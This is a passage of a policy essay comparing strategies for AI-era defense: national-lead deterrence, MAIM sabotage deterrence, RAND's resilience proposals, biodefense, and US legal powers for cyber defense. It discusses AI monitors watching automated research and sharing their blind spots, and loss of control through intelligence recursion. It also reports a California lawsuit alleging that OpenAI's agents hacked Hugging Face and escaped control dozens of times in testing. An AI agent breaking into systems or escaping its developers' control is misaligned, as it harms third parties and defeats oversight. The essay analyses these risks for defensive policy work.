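Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter that July defending open-weight models. Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business of selling closed models, which Amodei denies. His argument about biology doesn't depend on his motives, but Anthropic and the letter's signatories all have money at stake.

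He is more hopeful about cybersecurity. AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, but they are much less likely to kill people, and he sees at least some hope that defense can keep up if people invest in it properly.

### Anthropic's list of defenses

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, describes what proper investment would look like. Half of it covers duties for AI developers, and the other half lists ways to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Anthropic wrote it mainly for the US federal government, so the funding it calls for is generally public money.

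| Defense | Who would run it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that can spot unknown pathogens | National, local and international authorities | Governments |
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | DNA companies and makers of desktop DNA printers | Not stated |
| Faster development of drugs and vaccines with AI | AI developers together with biodefense institutes | Government |
| Security help for small utilities, schools and hospitals | Visiting engineers, regional security centers and contractors | Government |
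| Handling reports of software flaws | The national cybersecurity agency and coordinated defense bodies | Government |
| Installing fixes in critical infrastructure | Each operator, on a binding schedule | Government for the AI tools; not stated for the operators' work |
| Spare control hardware for power and water | A strategic government reserve | Government |

Much of the biological half doesn't involve AI. Anthropic wants stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, cleaner air in schools and hospitals, forensic teams that can quickly trace an attack to its source, and live drills for a severe outbreak. AI would mainly be used to speed up the development of new drugs and vaccines. Anthropic also wants antiviral medicines that work against many viruses, because doctors could hand them out before anyone has fully identified a new virus.

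AI does more in the cyber half. It would write software fixes, adapt them to old versions of a program and test that they don't break anything. It would also find and repair breaches within minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. Anthropic expects AI to discover so many flaws that the national cybersecurity agency will need to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports as it does now, each in under seven days.

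These proposals address several weaknesses in the earlier plans. Rescorla worried about critical systems that are short of money and staff, and Anthropic would send engineers to water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and school districts. The engineers would do routine work such as listing equipment, installing fixes promptly and taking control systems off the open internet. One tool is a data diode, which lets information flow in only one direction, so a waterworks can report its readings but nobody can send commands back through it.

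The binding schedule for fixes may be the most valuable item. In the earlier worked example, about a tenth of systems were still exposed when the window of six and a half months closed. A rule requiring everyone to install fixes within three months would allow more time than quick operators need, but if everyone obeyed it, all the systems in the example would be safe with more than three months to spare. Anthropic would sensibly adjust the schedule to what each sector can manage, but this could allow the longest delays in the places where an attack would do the most harm. For equipment that can no longer receive fixes, Anthropic proposes isolation and a publicly funded replacement program.

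Anthropic calls these measures necessary first steps, but gives no budget for them and no target for how much risk should remain. It offers much less on rogue AI, and admits that plans for resilience against loss of control are less mature than those for biology and computers. The research directions it calls promising include detecting AI systems that act outside their developers' control and building infrastructure to contain them or shut them down.

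The list would also be useful to a country with no lead. Respirators, for example, protect against a virus whether it was made in China, made in the United States or arose naturally. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree to most of the list. The lead matters only because it might provide time to do the work.

### The American plan and the case for endurance

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 emphasizes winning. As Jackson describes it, the plan expects national advantage to come from developing and deploying AI quickly. The main exception is its aim to keep the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models.

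The plan does include some defensive uses of AI. It encourages critical infrastructure owners to adopt AI tools for cyber defense and proposes a center under the Department of Homeland Security for sharing information about threats to AI systems. It also calls for institutions with federal research funding to order DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. These measures are useful, but the plan treats them as precautions accompanying the race. By July 2026, according to Amodei, the administration had also moved toward safety testing of the most capable models. Such tests can warn a hospital about coming threats, but its computers would still need to be fixed.

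Jackson argues that governments are overlooking the advantage a country could gain by handling AI accidents well. He expects these accidents to become a normal part of life, because people are putting unpredictable systems into infrastructure that is already too complex for anyone to foresee how failures will combine. After the short race to reach advanced AI, countries would compete for much longer while collecting its benefits and dealing with the damage. A country that handles the damage better could overtake the one that reached advanced AI first.

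He illustrates this with a runner-up whose losses from AI incidents are 5 percent lower than the winner's. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the runner-up gets it two years late. If the winner loses 95 a year to incidents, it keeps 5 and the runner-up keeps 9.75, so the runner-up's total overtakes the winner's about four years after the winner started. If the winner loses only 50 a year, catching up takes 42 years. With a three-month delay instead of two years, the times fall to about six months and five years. Resilience is therefore worth more when leads are short and incidents cause large losses.

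Aschenbrenner would object that the winner might not allow a long competition. In his account, a two-year lead brings complete military dominance, and a runner-up under another country's dominance can't count on being free to accumulate benefits. Jackson's argument works best if advanced AI turns out to be more like electricity than like the atomic bomb.

His recommendations are mostly limits on AI. A company might cap the number of orders an AI agent can place in an hour, so that one mistake isn't repeated thousands of times. A power company should keep the ability to run by hand. A datacenter operator should be able to stop one customer's misbehaving system without switching off the rest, which current datacenter designs make difficult. AI would help by monitoring other AI for unusual behavior. Most of the incidents he has in mind are much less severe than a national catastrophe, so his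 argument that resilience is an advantage doesn't show that a resilient country would survive a deliberate plague.

### Could the lead become the danger?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark argues that the alliance strategy is fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests, regardless of one's ethics or geopolitical preferences.

The simplest objection is that the lead runs out. Amodei replies that AI can help design the next generation of AI, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead. He wants to deny China chips during the next few years because he thinks the decisive systems will be built then. If he is right, even a modest lead could become a lasting one.

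But this reply makes it more likely that the lead provokes an attack. A rival has more reason to act now if it expects to fall permanently behind than if it expects to catch up next year. Situational Awareness concedes in a footnote that there will be a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before that enemy gets permanently ahead. The plan based on deterrence makes acting on that incentive a policy.

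Missile defense makes this worse, even though it is the most clearly defensive item on Aschenbrenner's list. A perfect shield around the United States would make other countries' nuclear missiles useless as a deterrent against it. Aschenbrenner also imagines AI that locates submarines, and swarms of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces before they can launch. To the Chinese government, a shield combined with those drones would look like preparation for a first strike.

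Both men answer that the other side will get a good offer. Aschenbrenner would make his once the United States is clearly going to win, partly to prevent a last desperate attack. But the dangerous period comes earlier, when the outcome is still uncertain. The country promising not to interfere could also break that promise without fear of punishment, and a government that has spent decades preparing to resist American power might not believe it.

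A lead also protects nobody if the leader can't control its own AI. Aschenbrenner answers that a lead would provide time for safety research. This is an advantage over a tight race, but six months or two years may not be enough to solve the problem, and racing for the lead makes the problem arrive sooner.

Finally, the leading government might turn its AI on its own people or its neighbors. The magazine Current Affairs attacks Amodei for wanting to give the US military such power when, it notes, the president had just invaded another country. It finds his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic. Buterin makes much the same complaint about such plans.

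Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence will bring a terrible temptation to crush dissent, and hopes that the American constitutional tradition will restrain it. Amodei is less confident, and ranks democracies with advanced AI second among those who might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party. He ranks AI companies, including his own, fourth. Democracies are normally safe from their own armies partly because a coup needs many people to cooperate, but a coup using a drone army might need only a handful. He also notes that some older safeguards are already eroding.

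His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. This rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. For autonomous weapons, he wants extreme care and perhaps oversight from outside the executive branch. These limits are much better than none, but they have to bind a government in a race, and each may slow it down. A government that fears losing will be tempted to put them off until it has won, when nobody could insist on them.

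### Would the defenses be ready in time?

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei argues that the defenses built during a lead would be enough. Aschenbrenner calls a healthy American lead "probably the safest path", and thinks the alternatives are a reckless race or a Chinese victory. He could be right even if the safest path has a large chance of ending in disaster. Amodei comes closest to directly addressing whether defenses would be enough. He says that defense in biology will probably fall short until technology changes the balance.

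The timing is the hardest part to justify. Anthropic says that surveillance systems, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build and can't be set up in a crisis. If the work takes three years and starts when the alliance has a two-year lead, it finishes a year after the lead runs out. With the three-month lead that Raschka's figures suggest, it finishes almost three years after. Robot factories might eventually cut the three years to a few months, but they don't exist yet, and Amodei thought in January 2026 that models without safeguards might soon be able to guide someone with a science degree in a field other than biology through making a biological weapon.

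A government could avoid much of this problem by starting the work before it has any particular lead, as Anthropic recommends. It would then need to measure its progress. This is fairly easy for software, because officials can count the waterworks that have installed last month's fixes. For biology, they could repeat the test with the 1918 flu sequence every year and publish how many companies still fill the order.

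## What is left for defender AI when the plan is deterrence?

Hendrycks and colleagues build their plan around the risk that a country will attack before its rival pulls permanently ahead, which is a serious problem for the national-lead strategy. Their proposed standoff, MAIM, is meant to make the threat of sabotage predictable enough to keep the peace. That threat provides most of the protection against rival states, so defender AI has fewer and stranger jobs than in the other plans.

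### Different policies for states and terrorists

Superintelligence Strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. It proposes deterring rival states, which have datacenters to lose. Terrorists have no datacenters and may not care what they lose, so against them the paper relies on nonproliferation, including safeguards that developers build into their models. Competitiveness means building up the country's own strength, including by making AI chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

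Deterrence would proceed in steps. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would begin with spying and covert interference. If these failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the rival a chance to back down, though the law probably does not permit all of them.

The bid that worries the authors most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety, argues that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The paper also describes recursion as a plausible way to lose control of the AI, so even a country's allies would have reason to fear it. On this view, a government shouldn't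 relax just because its best models are only three months behind.

### Why defenders might be late

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favors attackers, partly because cures and software fixes are slow to reach the people who need them. They also stress that one missed flaw can be enough for an attack to succeed. Suppose a power company's software has 100 serious flaws, and the defenders have a 99 percent chance of fixing each one in time. The chance that they miss at least one is 63 percent. If attackers have a 50 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the chance that they find at least one the defenders missed is 39 percent.

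But the same reasoning can favor defenders once the attacker is inside. If an attack takes ten steps and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of completing each one unnoticed, the whole attack goes unnoticed only 35 percent of the time. The argument that one flaw is enough is therefore weaker for a well-monitored network than for a system with a single layer of defense.

The argument is strongest in biology, where nobody can isolate an infected city the way an engineer disconnects a server. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), also argues that biological threats favor offense, partly because defense is diffuse, expensive and usually reactive.

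### A rule for what should spread

Superintelligence Strategy bases its decision rule on whether a technology favors attackers or defenders and how much damage it could do. The rule is sometimes easy to apply. Under this rule, an AI that designs better air filters should spread, and governments should restrict a model that coaches a novice through making a pathogen. The paper leaves open cases like a voice-cloning tool that helps swindlers rob people one at a time.

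The rule is harder to apply to a model that finds software flaws, because the same model may favor defenders of a browser but attackers of a waterworks. A company that sells access can deal with this by choosing who gets the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a company that publishes the weights has to make one decision for everyone.

The same model might be safe to release once the waterworks has replaced its old equipment. A sensible purpose for nonproliferation is therefore to hold a capability back until its likely targets can cope with it.

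There may be very little time, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Guarding weights doesn't stop a developer from giving them away, and chip controls can only make the next model more expensive to train. The nonproliferation part of the plan has probably aged worst since its publication in March 2025.

### The jobs that remain

The most original job for defender AI is inspection. A state that promises not to run an intelligence recursion needs a way to prove it is keeping its word, but it won't let foreign inspectors read its code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending in an AI instead. It would examine the code and commands at the datacenter, then issue a short report, or just a verdict on whether the project was following the rules. The two governments could wipe the AI's memory afterward, so it wouldn't leave with secrets as a human inspector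 would.

Both governments would have to trust the AI inspector. China would worry that an American-built inspector contained a hidden program for sending secrets home, and the United States would worry about the same thing in a Chinese one. They could build it together and examine every part, but as Buterin points out about downloaded models, seeing the weights doesn't show how a model was trained. The inspected state could also show the AI false records.

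A good inspector could still be very valuable, because most alarms about a rare event are false. Suppose a rival has 100 large AI projects and one of them is an intelligence recursion. Spies who recognize a real recursion 95 percent of the time, and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless projects, would raise about six alarms, five of them false. If AI inspection cut the false alarms to one harmless project in 200, an alarm would be right about two times in three, up from one in six, though that is still a poor basis for attacking a nuclear power.

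The technology for verifying what AI datacenters are doing is at an early stage. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation help lead a consortium to develop it. The consortium would coordinate building one fully verifiable datacenter. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to be able to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

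AI companies would use defender AI to monitor their own automated research. People can't read everything thousands of AI researchers do around the clock, so other AI systems would have to watch them and alert a person when something looked wrong. The monitor might share the blind spots of the systems it watches, especially if it is a copy of the same model. Rivals might have mixed feelings about a good monitor. It would make an accident less likely, but it could also help a bid for dominance succeed by making a recursion safer to run.

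In a deterrence plan, the defensive jobs that matter most to Buterin, and to Narayanan and Kapoor, have a supporting role. Hendrycks and colleagues want society to use the time gained through nonproliferation to become more resilient, and AI would help by repairing software and developing treatments. Toner's adaptation buffer works in much the same way, but she treats this preparation as the main strategy.

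The operators of defensive AI are therefore mostly intelligence services, militaries and large AI companies. Intelligence services watch the rival, militaries prepare the sabotage, and companies monitor their own research and screen their customers. Hospitals and cities have little to do in this plan until the resilience work begins.

### Datacenters that have to stay vulnerable

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited their defenses against nuclear missiles. They agreed to this because a country with a good enough shield might be tempted to strike first. Aschenbrenner's missile shield looks threatening for the same reason.

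Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. A state whose datacenters are safe from sabotage can make a bid for superintelligence without fearing the consequences, so fortifying them looks like preparation for one. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid any hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They add that today's projects are easy targets because frontier datacenters are large and hot, which makes them hard to hide underground, and most labs have lax security.

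Defensive accelerationism takes nearly the opposite approach. Buterin wants to make targets hard to attack so that nobody has to threaten anybody, while MAIM works only if the most important targets stay exposed. The conflict is limited, since under both plans waterworks and hospitals should be hard to hack. Buterin's emergency pause would also let outsiders stop the big datacenters, but it could only stop everyone at once, whereas MAIM lets each rival choose its target.

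Leaving datacenters exposed is also hard when defenders depend on them. A waterworks that uses a large AI model to watch for intruders loses that monitoring if someone disables the datacenter running the model. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that attacks on AI datacenters could cause disruptions that spread through other critical infrastructure, and calls for an extra $2 billion of cyber and physical defenses by 2030.

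One might try to fortify only the datacenters that serve customers, leaving those that train new models exposed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes fortified datacenters that run finished models while protecting them from the most capable foreign governments. They use strict partitions, one-way data links and mathematical proofs about the software, and the researchers think they could be built now with proven technology.

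The separation doesn't work very well for an intelligence recursion, though. An AI that does research is itself a finished model at work, so a fortified facility could house thousands of them. Keeping hackers out would also remove the mild steps from the escalation ladder without stopping a missile, so a worried rival would have only violent options left. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on and sabotage it without bombs.

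The nonproliferation part of the same plan requires model weights that terrorists can't steal. The plan therefore needs security that keeps out a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence agency, and the gap between their abilities will shrink as gangs get better AI hacking tools.

### Can a rival see the line?

Deterrence requires both sides to have some idea of what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney's earlier article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. AI progress is gradual, so a state can keep adding computing power and automating a little more of its research without ever doing anything that clearly deserves a response. The article also points out that distributed or underground computing might hide a project, and that even when a project is visible, rivals may not be able to tell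 how dangerous its AI is. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan acknowledges.

Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, replies that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect one. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the suspect project, such as ordinary industry, but that would be closer to blackmail than to defense.

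He also thinks fully automated research is a dangerously late place to draw the line, since some people expect recursive self-improvement to go too fast for anyone to respond. He would draw it much earlier, when someone manufactures advanced chips or gathers large numbers of them in one place, because outsiders can see these steps more easily. This would also delay useful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, develops the idea into an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep today's safe applications.

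Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. If talks fail, the state being sabotaged would learn from the first mild attack that it had gone too far.

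MAIM's proponents are right that a vague threat can deter. But the example also works against MAIM, because the same American threat might cover a cyberattack on a datacenter or the power plant that supplies it. Wildeford and Delaney make this point by citing the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review. For MAIM to work, China would have to believe that the United States is serious enough about its threats to be dangerous, but that sabotage would not start a nuclear war.

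On visibility, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM removes the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM reduces it. States that had prepared and practiced sabotage, and had announced that they might use it, could be quicker to act on a false alarm than states that hadn't. Inspections would help, but none are in place yet, so the plan would begin with its most unstable period.

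### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make an opponent regret an action even if it succeeds, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the opponent that the action will fail. Abecassis classifies sabotage of an AI project as denial, because its purpose is to make the project fail, and notes that credible denial tends to be more stable than punishment. The broader hostilities at the top of the ladder are punishment.

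He doubts that the denial would be strong enough. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model if someone interferes with its training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. As a rough illustration, a 12-month project that lost 11 percent of its computing power at the start, and never replaced it, would take about six weeks longer. It would have to lose a third of its computing power to be delayed by six months. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other, and both continue, but more slowly. This suggests a war of attrition more than a standoff, though the exercises are only games.

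There are reasons to expect more from sabotage. Delaney notes that computing power is very concentrated, and that China might plant malicious code in an American model or claim that it had. The American military might then be afraid to use its own AI. Defender AI could also check models for tampering, but a state that did this well would be hardening its project, which MAIM discourages.

The threat of sabotage might not deter a state from racing, even if the sabotage would work. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state loses its program whether it gives in or a rival sabotages it. If the state would lose nothing more through sabotage than by giving in, it might as well race and hope to avoid sabotage.

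Hendrycks and Khoja have a decent reply, which is to tie the threat to the most dangerous methods, especially a recursion, so that a state that gave those up could keep the rest of its AI industry. Backing down would then hurt the state much less than losing its datacenters. They also think the threat is useful even when it fails to stop a race, because the racing state has to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refuses inspections and carries on, other states learn its intentions.

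But they describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so a strike on an American or Chinese datacenter would be far riskier. They think states would accept the risk because the alternative is domination.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. These are one researcher's guesses, and the last two affect each other, since China is more likely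 to attack if it expects the United States to back down. Still, they show how quickly the odds fall when a plan depends on several plausible steps. Even at 80 percent for each step, the chance of all three is only 51 percent.

MAIM could be worth aiming for even if it is unlikely to happen. Delaney says this depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to align superintelligence without a slowdown, and how much worse one thinks a future shared with China would be than a future dominated by the United States. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless without a long pause could reasonably accept some risk of war to get one.

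### RAND's opposite advice

In 2026 RAND researchers proposed almost the reverse of MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, keep up with Chinese AI, and gather better intelligence on everyone's progress. Most importantly, it would prepare the whole society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents, through much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at running services in a degraded state. Mazarr calls this plan "Resilient Equilibrium".

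Mazarr thinks the threats in MAIM aren't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one side gains total control. He expects the dangers to be more like a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist's pathogen or an AI system that escapes control, and bombing a rival's datacenters wouldn't fix those.

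His disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is partly about the lessons of the Cold War. The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses, but both superpowers also put great effort into protecting their own missiles, in silos and submarines, so that they could always retaliate, which made a surprise attack pointless. Even the ABM Treaty let the Americans defend one field of missiles. So the Cold War doesn't settle whether hardening is dangerous in general. The danger of hardening a datacenter depends on whether it is more like a submarine, which a country needs in order to retaliate, or more like a site where the country is building a weapon that will make it impossible for rivals to retaliate.

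Both descriptions could be true of the same datacenter at different times. If AI progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, protecting datacenters should make everyone calmer. But if a recursion can produce superintelligence within months, a rival should fear a protected datacenter, and a promise of restraint probably wouldn't reassure the rival. Mazarr admits that a single sharp threshold would change his conclusions.

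Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, try to depend less on that forecast. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This gives defender AI much more to do than MAIM does. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* goes further and suggests that AI's skill at detection, monitoring and verification might let rivals move from offensive weapons to defensive ones. But if Amodei is right that only comparably powerful AI can stop drones and hackers, a country would still have to stay near the frontier for any of this to work.

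### Deterring a biological attack by surviving it

MAIM would do little about a terrorist with a pathogen. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial both insufficient here. Punishment requires knowing who did it, and a biological attack may look like a natural outbreak for months. Some attackers also don't fear punishment. Denial requires keeping the skills and equipment from everyone who might misuse them, which governments can't reliably do because both are spreading through the laboratories and companies that make medicines.

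The Belfer plan proposes "deterrence by resilience". If a country can detect an outbreak early, treat people quickly and recover, an attacker has less to gain from causing one. The authors present this as a new model, but much of it is denial under their own broad definition, which includes stopping an opponent from achieving its objectives. MAIM denies a rival success by sabotaging its project, while the Belfer plan would let many attacks begin and try to limit what the attackers gain.

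Defender AI has a role at most stages. It would help laboratories recognize unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and design drugs and vaccines. It would also look for signs that an organism was engineered, and an existing US intelligence research program on this would become a permanent service. Finding such signs would restore some of the threat of punishment. Its operators would include health agencies, sequencing companies, hospitals and a proposed public-private institute with its own computing power, as well as the intelligence services that dominate MAIM.

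The authors still want mandatory DNA screening, safety tests for advanced models and tighter control of dangerous biological data. But they openly doubt that such restrictions will hold worldwide, so they devote much of their effort to what happens if they fail.

Whether resilience deters an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. A government that hopes to weaken an enemy's army might give up if the outbreak would probably die out, particularly since the disease could spread back to its own people. Someone who wants to kill strangers might attack even if the defenses would cut the deaths from a million to a thousand. The defenses would not have deterred that attacker, but they would have saved many lives, and they would also help against natural diseases. MAIM offers no similar benefit if its threats fail, and a state then has to choose between attacking a nuclear-armed rival and accepting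 the superintelligence it was trying to prevent.

Neither plan includes a strong claim that its measures would be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on a more stable and verifiable arrangement. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say their measures would make attacks less attractive and less harmful, but they don't say how many deaths a successful defense would still allow.

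They also worry about time. While they were writing, the evaluation organization METR revised its estimate of how fast AI agents are improving. It found that the length of the tasks agents can complete by themselves, mostly in software and cybersecurity, had been doubling about every 4.3 months since 2023. Its earlier analysis, which covered a longer period, had put the doubling time at seven months. If a national network of pathogen sensors took three years to build, task length would grow about 330-fold in that time at the faster rate, compared with 35-fold at the slower one. These tasks don't measure skill at making pathogens, so the biological danger may grow more slowly. But a network that the government designs against today's threats could still be out of date when it opens.

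## Who has the legal power to do the defending?

A defense that works, arrives in time and covers enough targets can still fail if nobody is legally allowed to use it. US law gives people a lot of freedom to protect their own computers but much less to access anyone else's. The table lists six defensive acts from least to most intrusive.

| Defensive act | Who may do it under US law | Plans that need it most | What has no lawful operator |
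|---|---|---|---|
| Securing one's own systems | The owner, or anyone with the owner's consent | All four | Ordering most waterworks to install fixes |
| Sharing threat data | Companies and agencies, with special protection until December 11, 2026 | "AI as Normal Technology", national lead | Sharing suspicious DNA orders with the same protection |
| Cleaning other people's infected machines | The FBI, with a warrant | "AI as Normal Technology" | Repairing vulnerable machines before an attack, without consent |
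| Disabling an attacker's machines | The FBI, the military and intelligence agencies; companies only through a court | National lead, deterrence | A company's own counterattack |
| Restricting a model | The developer, and the Commerce Department within limits | National lead, deterrence | Recalling an open-weight model; Buterin's hardware pause |
| Sabotaging a foreign project | The president, through the military or intelligence agencies | Deterrence | Most peacetime sabotage, under international law |

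### Securing one's own systems

A hospital doesn't need the government's permission to have an AI find and fix flaws in its network. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly lets companies monitor and defend their own systems, and other people's systems with written consent.

All four plans rely on this freedom, but the law seldom requires anyone to use it. One exception is the high-voltage electricity grid, whose operators must review new security fixes at least every 35 days and then have another 35 days to install them or write a plan for reducing the risk. A fix can therefore legally wait ten weeks. That is well within a six-month defender's window, but the model that Ament and colleagues tested turned a published fix into an attack in less than two days.

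Waterworks have no such deadlines. Federal law requires the larger ones to assess their risks every five years. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to add cybersecurity to their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations sued, an appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. The national cybersecurity agency can order federal civilian departments, but not cities, to install a fix by a certain date. Anthropic's binding schedule for critical infrastructure would therefore probably need an act of Congress, at least for water.

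Outside researchers find many of the flaws, and the law protects them less well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law since 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and take information from it. A researcher can usually study a program on her own laptop, but she takes a risk if she probes a hospital's live server without permission, even if she means to report what she finds. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but the hospital can still sue her, and a later attorney general could drop the policy.

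In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan include "safe harbors" for safety research among the measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so researchers who look for dangers in an AI system risk being sued or losing their accounts. A safe harbor would protect them from both.

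Kapoor and Narayanan prefer many regulators to one, which would also divide legal power among them. A health regulator would oversee AI in hospitals and a banking regulator AI in banks, so no single official could get everything wrong. But as the water case shows, a regulator may turn out to lack a power that everyone assumed it had, and no other agency can easily step in. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this kind of governance is hard to win support for in a country where too many people can veto things.

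### Making somebody pay for weak security

Liability could push owners to take steps that no regulator can order. Buterin would hold users of AI liable first, because they decide what it does and because this would encourage companies to build AI that stays under its user's control. Some users are anonymous or have no money, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that develop an AI or offer it as a service.

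His most unusual idea is to make owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment on its way to causing a catastrophe. If an AI hijacked a university's computers and used them to shut down the power grid, the university would have to pay for some of the damage.

Suppose better security costs the university $50,000 and cuts the chance of such a hijacking from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. If its share of the damage would be $10 million, the improvement saves it $80,000 on average and is worth buying. But if the university could pay only $2 million before going bankrupt, the improvement saves it only $16,000, which is less than it costs. The rule therefore gives the least incentive to small, poor institutions, which often have the worst security. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could demand better security before covering them. Cities own many of the waterworks, and state law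 often limits lawsuits against cities, so legislatures would have to change those laws too.

California is testing nearly the opposite principle in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November 2026 because the company's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta writes that computer users "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Under Buterin's rule, Hugging Face might itself have been sued if the agents had used its servers to cause a catastrophe.

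A legislature could adopt both rules, making the developer pay for letting the AI out and the owner pay for leaving a system open. Each would then argue in court that the other could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

California is suing under two state laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Neither requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, and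 that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards.

If California wins, developers everywhere will have a strong reason to contain their models during tests, since they can't easily avoid doing business in the state. A settlement would change OpenAI's behavior but leave the legal question open for everyone else. Courts could also answer that question in other cases. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law.

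These suits also depend on information that the companies hold. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports California's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, announces a group of 15 states seeking more openness about the breach. A court can punish carelessness only if somebody can show what happened, so Narayanan and Kapoor's transparency rules are more useful to Buterin's plan than they might appear.

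### When nobody meant to break in

Federal hacking law fits break-ins by AI agents badly. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that the law assumes a human intended the break-in. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly used a previously unknown flaw to get into another organization's systems would commit a crime, but thinks the question is harder when an agent does it unprompted.

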